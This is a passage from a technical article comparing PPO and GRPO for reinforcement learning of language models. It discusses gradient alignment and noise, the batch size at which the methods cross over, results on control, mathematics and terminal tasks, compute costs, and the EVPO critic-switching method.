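Wei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, designed their study to avoid such confounding. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Within each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, used the same number of rollouts per update and maximised the same objective. Like SAO, this objective leaves out outdated tokens, here those with a probability ratio below 0.5 or above 5.

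The study covers three settings:

- **Control tasks:** small networks learned to swing up a pendulum (Pendulum) or to run (HalfCheetah) in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. The only reward came at the end, as it usually does for language models.
- **Mathematics:** Qwen2.5-3B Base trained on 10,000 problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens.
- **Terminal tasks:** Qwen3.5-4B learned to complete tasks on a command line, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

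PPO used a length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A lower $\alpha$ makes PPO rely more on the critic. The critic's targets always used $\lambda = 1$. PPO sampled one rollout per prompt and GRPO usually sampled 16, so at the same batch size PPO trained on more prompts.

### Direction and noise

The mean squared error of a gradient estimate depends on both its direction and its length. But Adam and similar optimisers largely cancel the length, so Wei and colleagues consider only the direction. They describe each method by two numbers, its alignment $c$ and its noise scale $\nu$. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the method's average estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way. The noise scale is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

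A batch gradient is the average gradient $\mu$ plus noise. With $B$ rollouts, the expected squared length of the noise is $\nu \lVert \mu \rVert^2 / B$, so the expected squared length of the whole gradient is $\lVert \mu \rVert^2 (1 + \nu/B)$. Its component in the true direction averages $c \lVert \mu \rVert$. Dividing this by the typical length gives the approximate expected cosine:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

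More rollouts reduce the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. A useful critic lowers the noise $\nu$, but bootstrapping from an imperfect one lowers $c$. PPO can therefore be better with small batches, where noise matters more, and GRPO with large ones.

In an invented example, PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, and GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$.

| Rollouts per batch | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
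|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 1,024 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 3,160 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which the methods cross. If $k$ is the square of GRPO's alignment divided by the square of PPO's, here 0.9025/0.64 ≈ 1.41, then

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1} \approx \frac{2{,}000 - 1.41 \times 500}{0.41} \approx 3{,}160.$$

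Below this size, the critic saves rollouts. GRPO would need about 340 to match PPO's direction with 128.

If PPO relied less on the critic, its alignment might rise to 0.94 and its noise scale to 1,000, which would move the crossing point to about 46,000 rollouts. Beyond that point GRPO would have almost no advantage, because its alignment has an upper limit of 0.95, compared with 0.94 for PPO.

Longer tasks should also delay the crossing. Wei and colleagues prove that if the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a gradient estimate without a baseline grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. This is because the gradients of different tokens' log probabilities are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add up. If a longer task doubled both noise scales in the example, the crossing point would double to about 6,300. The proof gives only an upper limit, so the noise may grow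 more slowly.

The researchers tested the model in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ with batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The median prediction error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. When the episodes became 40 times as long, GRPO's noise scale grew from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum.

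In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO after the first 500 updates. Its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic does not reliably reduce noise. With heavy bootstrapping, PPO's alignment also got worse as training went on.

The explanation based on $c$ and $\nu$ fits the language-model results, but Wei and colleagues did not measure these quantities in this way for those models. The link between the cosine and progress is also less direct there, because training used slightly outdated rollouts and Adam.

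### Where PPO led and where GRPO caught up

At the largest batch sizes in the control tasks, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. With longer episodes, it needed larger batches to take the lead, as the model predicts. Against PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ in Pendulum, GRPO took the lead at 4 rollouts per batch when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25 and at 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, GRPO never led, and PPO with the two higher settings of $\alpha$ was still ahead at the largest batch.

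The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests, over three training runs per entry.

| Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

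The best PPO version beat GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 rollouts and by 1.9 with 16. With 1,024 or more rollouts, GRPO tied with the two PPO versions that relied less on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily. At 1,024 rollouts, PPO scored 1.8 points lower with $\alpha = 0.1$ than with $\alpha = 0.5$, a far larger difference than the 0.2 points between GRPO and the best PPO version.

GRPO is at a particular disadvantage with the smallest batches. With 4 rollouts, it had two prompts and two answers to each. If the policy solves half the problems, a quarter of such batches contain no prompt whose two answers receive different rewards, so they provide no training signal. This is a real drawback of using groups, but few developers would train with so few answers. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO's accuracy had stopped rising, so the tie may be partly due to the limits of a 3-billion-parameter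 model on these tests, and not only to equally good gradients.

On the terminal tasks, PPO's lead was larger and persisted at larger batch sizes. The scores are averages over two sets of command-line tasks, and the model scored 18.0 before training.

| Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

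PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048. SAO's comparisons used 128 rollouts per batch, a size at which these results also suggest a critic would help.

Each terminal score comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated the evaluation eight times, which measures the noise in testing but not the differences between training runs. The better setting of $\alpha$ changed between 128 and 512 rollouts, perhaps by chance. PPO's lead is more credible because it appeared in all four comparisons at the smaller sizes, but a second set of runs could make it much larger or smaller.

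The critics were also given privileged information: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. To check whether this mattered in mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained PPO at $\alpha = 1.5$ with an ordinary critic. At the last token, the privileged critic had an explained variance of 0.97 and the ordinary one 0.53, yet the policies' average test scores differed by at most 0.3 points. Privileged information therefore does not explain PPO's lead in mathematics. The researchers report no such check for the terminal tasks, where a critic might learn much more from the hidden tests about what the agent still has to do.

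### What the same score costs

At the same batch size, PPO uses more compute than GRPO because it also has to run and train the critic. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated the GPU-hours for each language-model run. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 rollouts per batch used 91 GPU-hours and scored 33.8. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per batch and 342 GPU-hours to reach a similar score of 32.9.

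The 91 GPU-hours exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 more. All the PPO runs in this setting used the same pretrained critic, but a developer who trained only one policy would need about 141 GPU-hours in total, still less than half of GRPO's.

At 2,048 rollouts per batch, GRPO had the advantage instead. It matched both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less compute, so PPO used about 22% to 41% more. Generating the rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours. At that share, a critic should add only 20% to the compute, according to the earlier estimate. PPO's extra compute was higher, perhaps partly because GRPO does not train on groups whose rewards are all the same.

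In mathematics, PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ was among the most efficient choices at small compute budgets. At large budgets, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts per batch had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with 4,096. Critic pretraining took only half a GPU-hour, so it hardly affects the comparison.

These estimates assume efficient software and exclude time when GPUs are idle, including any time GRPO spends waiting for the slowest rollout in a group. They also exclude the cost of the CPUs that run the agents' commands, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts. Including either would make a critic look better in the comparison between 128 and 512 rollouts. Paid software tools or human feedback would have a similar effect, because they make each rollout more expensive.

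All the runs in a setting had the same number of updates, so the runs with larger batches also saw more data. This does not affect comparisons at a fixed batch size, but a longer run with small batches might have used less compute than a short one with large batches. Each language-model setting used only one policy model, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The experiments do not show how the crossing point changes with the size of the policy or the critic.

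### Switching between a critic and a group average

The choice need not stay the same throughout training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, keep a critic but ignore it whenever its predictions would add noise. Their analysis concerns $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline. Let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance of the true values of the prefixes, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the critic's errors and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance in the reward that remains even when the true value is known. The advantages then have a variance of $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2$ with the critic and $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_V^2$ with the average reward. The explained variance is

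$$\text{EV} = \frac{\sigma_V^2 - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_r^2},$$

which is positive exactly when the critic gives the lower variance.

Suppose $\sigma_V^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma_r^2 = 0.20$. Using the average reward as the baseline gives a variance of 0.24. A critic with an error variance of 0.06 raises this to 0.26 and has an explained variance of about −0.08. A perfect critic would lower the variance only to 0.20, while an untrained critic with an error variance of 1 would raise it to 1.20, five times the variance with the average. Under these assumptions, avoiding a very bad critic early in training matters more than having an excellent one later.

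For each prompt, EVPO samples a group of rollouts and computes the explained variance within that group. If the explained variance is positive, EVPO uses the critic's predictions as the baseline. Otherwise it uses the group's average reward. A critic cannot get a positive explained variance just by predicting which prompts are easy, because all the rollouts in a group share the same prompt. But a single group gives a noisy estimate, and Pan and colleagues do not prove how often the rule chooses correctly. The choice also depends on the rewards used in the update, so the baseline proof no longer applies exactly.

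Experiments in two games support the idea that a bad critic does harm. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the policy learned slowly for about 150 steps while the critic's explained variance stayed low. Using the average reward for the first 50 steps helped, as did training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand. In FrozenLake, a grid game with random movements, adding noise to a trained critic's predictions made the policy worse, and with enough noise its performance collapsed.

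Pan and colleagues then compared the methods on Sokoban, FrozenLake, the simulated shop WebShop and competition mathematics. The table gives each method's best success rate on the validation tasks.

| Method | Sokoban (%) | FrozenLake (%) | WebShop (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
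| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

PPO scored far higher than GRPO on the three agent tasks, but the two were nearly equal on mathematics. Each score comes from only 32 tasks with 16 attempts each, so the 0.6-point difference on mathematics is well within the margin of error. In Sokoban, GRPO barely improved on the starting model, which suggests that its training failed there, though better settings might fix this.

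EVPO had the highest score on every task. On three of the four tasks, it used the average reward less often as training went on, as one would expect if the critic was improving. Moving the threshold for explained variance from 0 to −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2 lowered the scores. The main comparison does not list PPO with the 200 steps of critic training that had helped in Sokoban, so a simple warm-up might produce much of EVPO's lead.

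EVPO also lacks the memory savings that made GRPO attractive, because it keeps and trains the critic throughout, even in steps that use only the group average.
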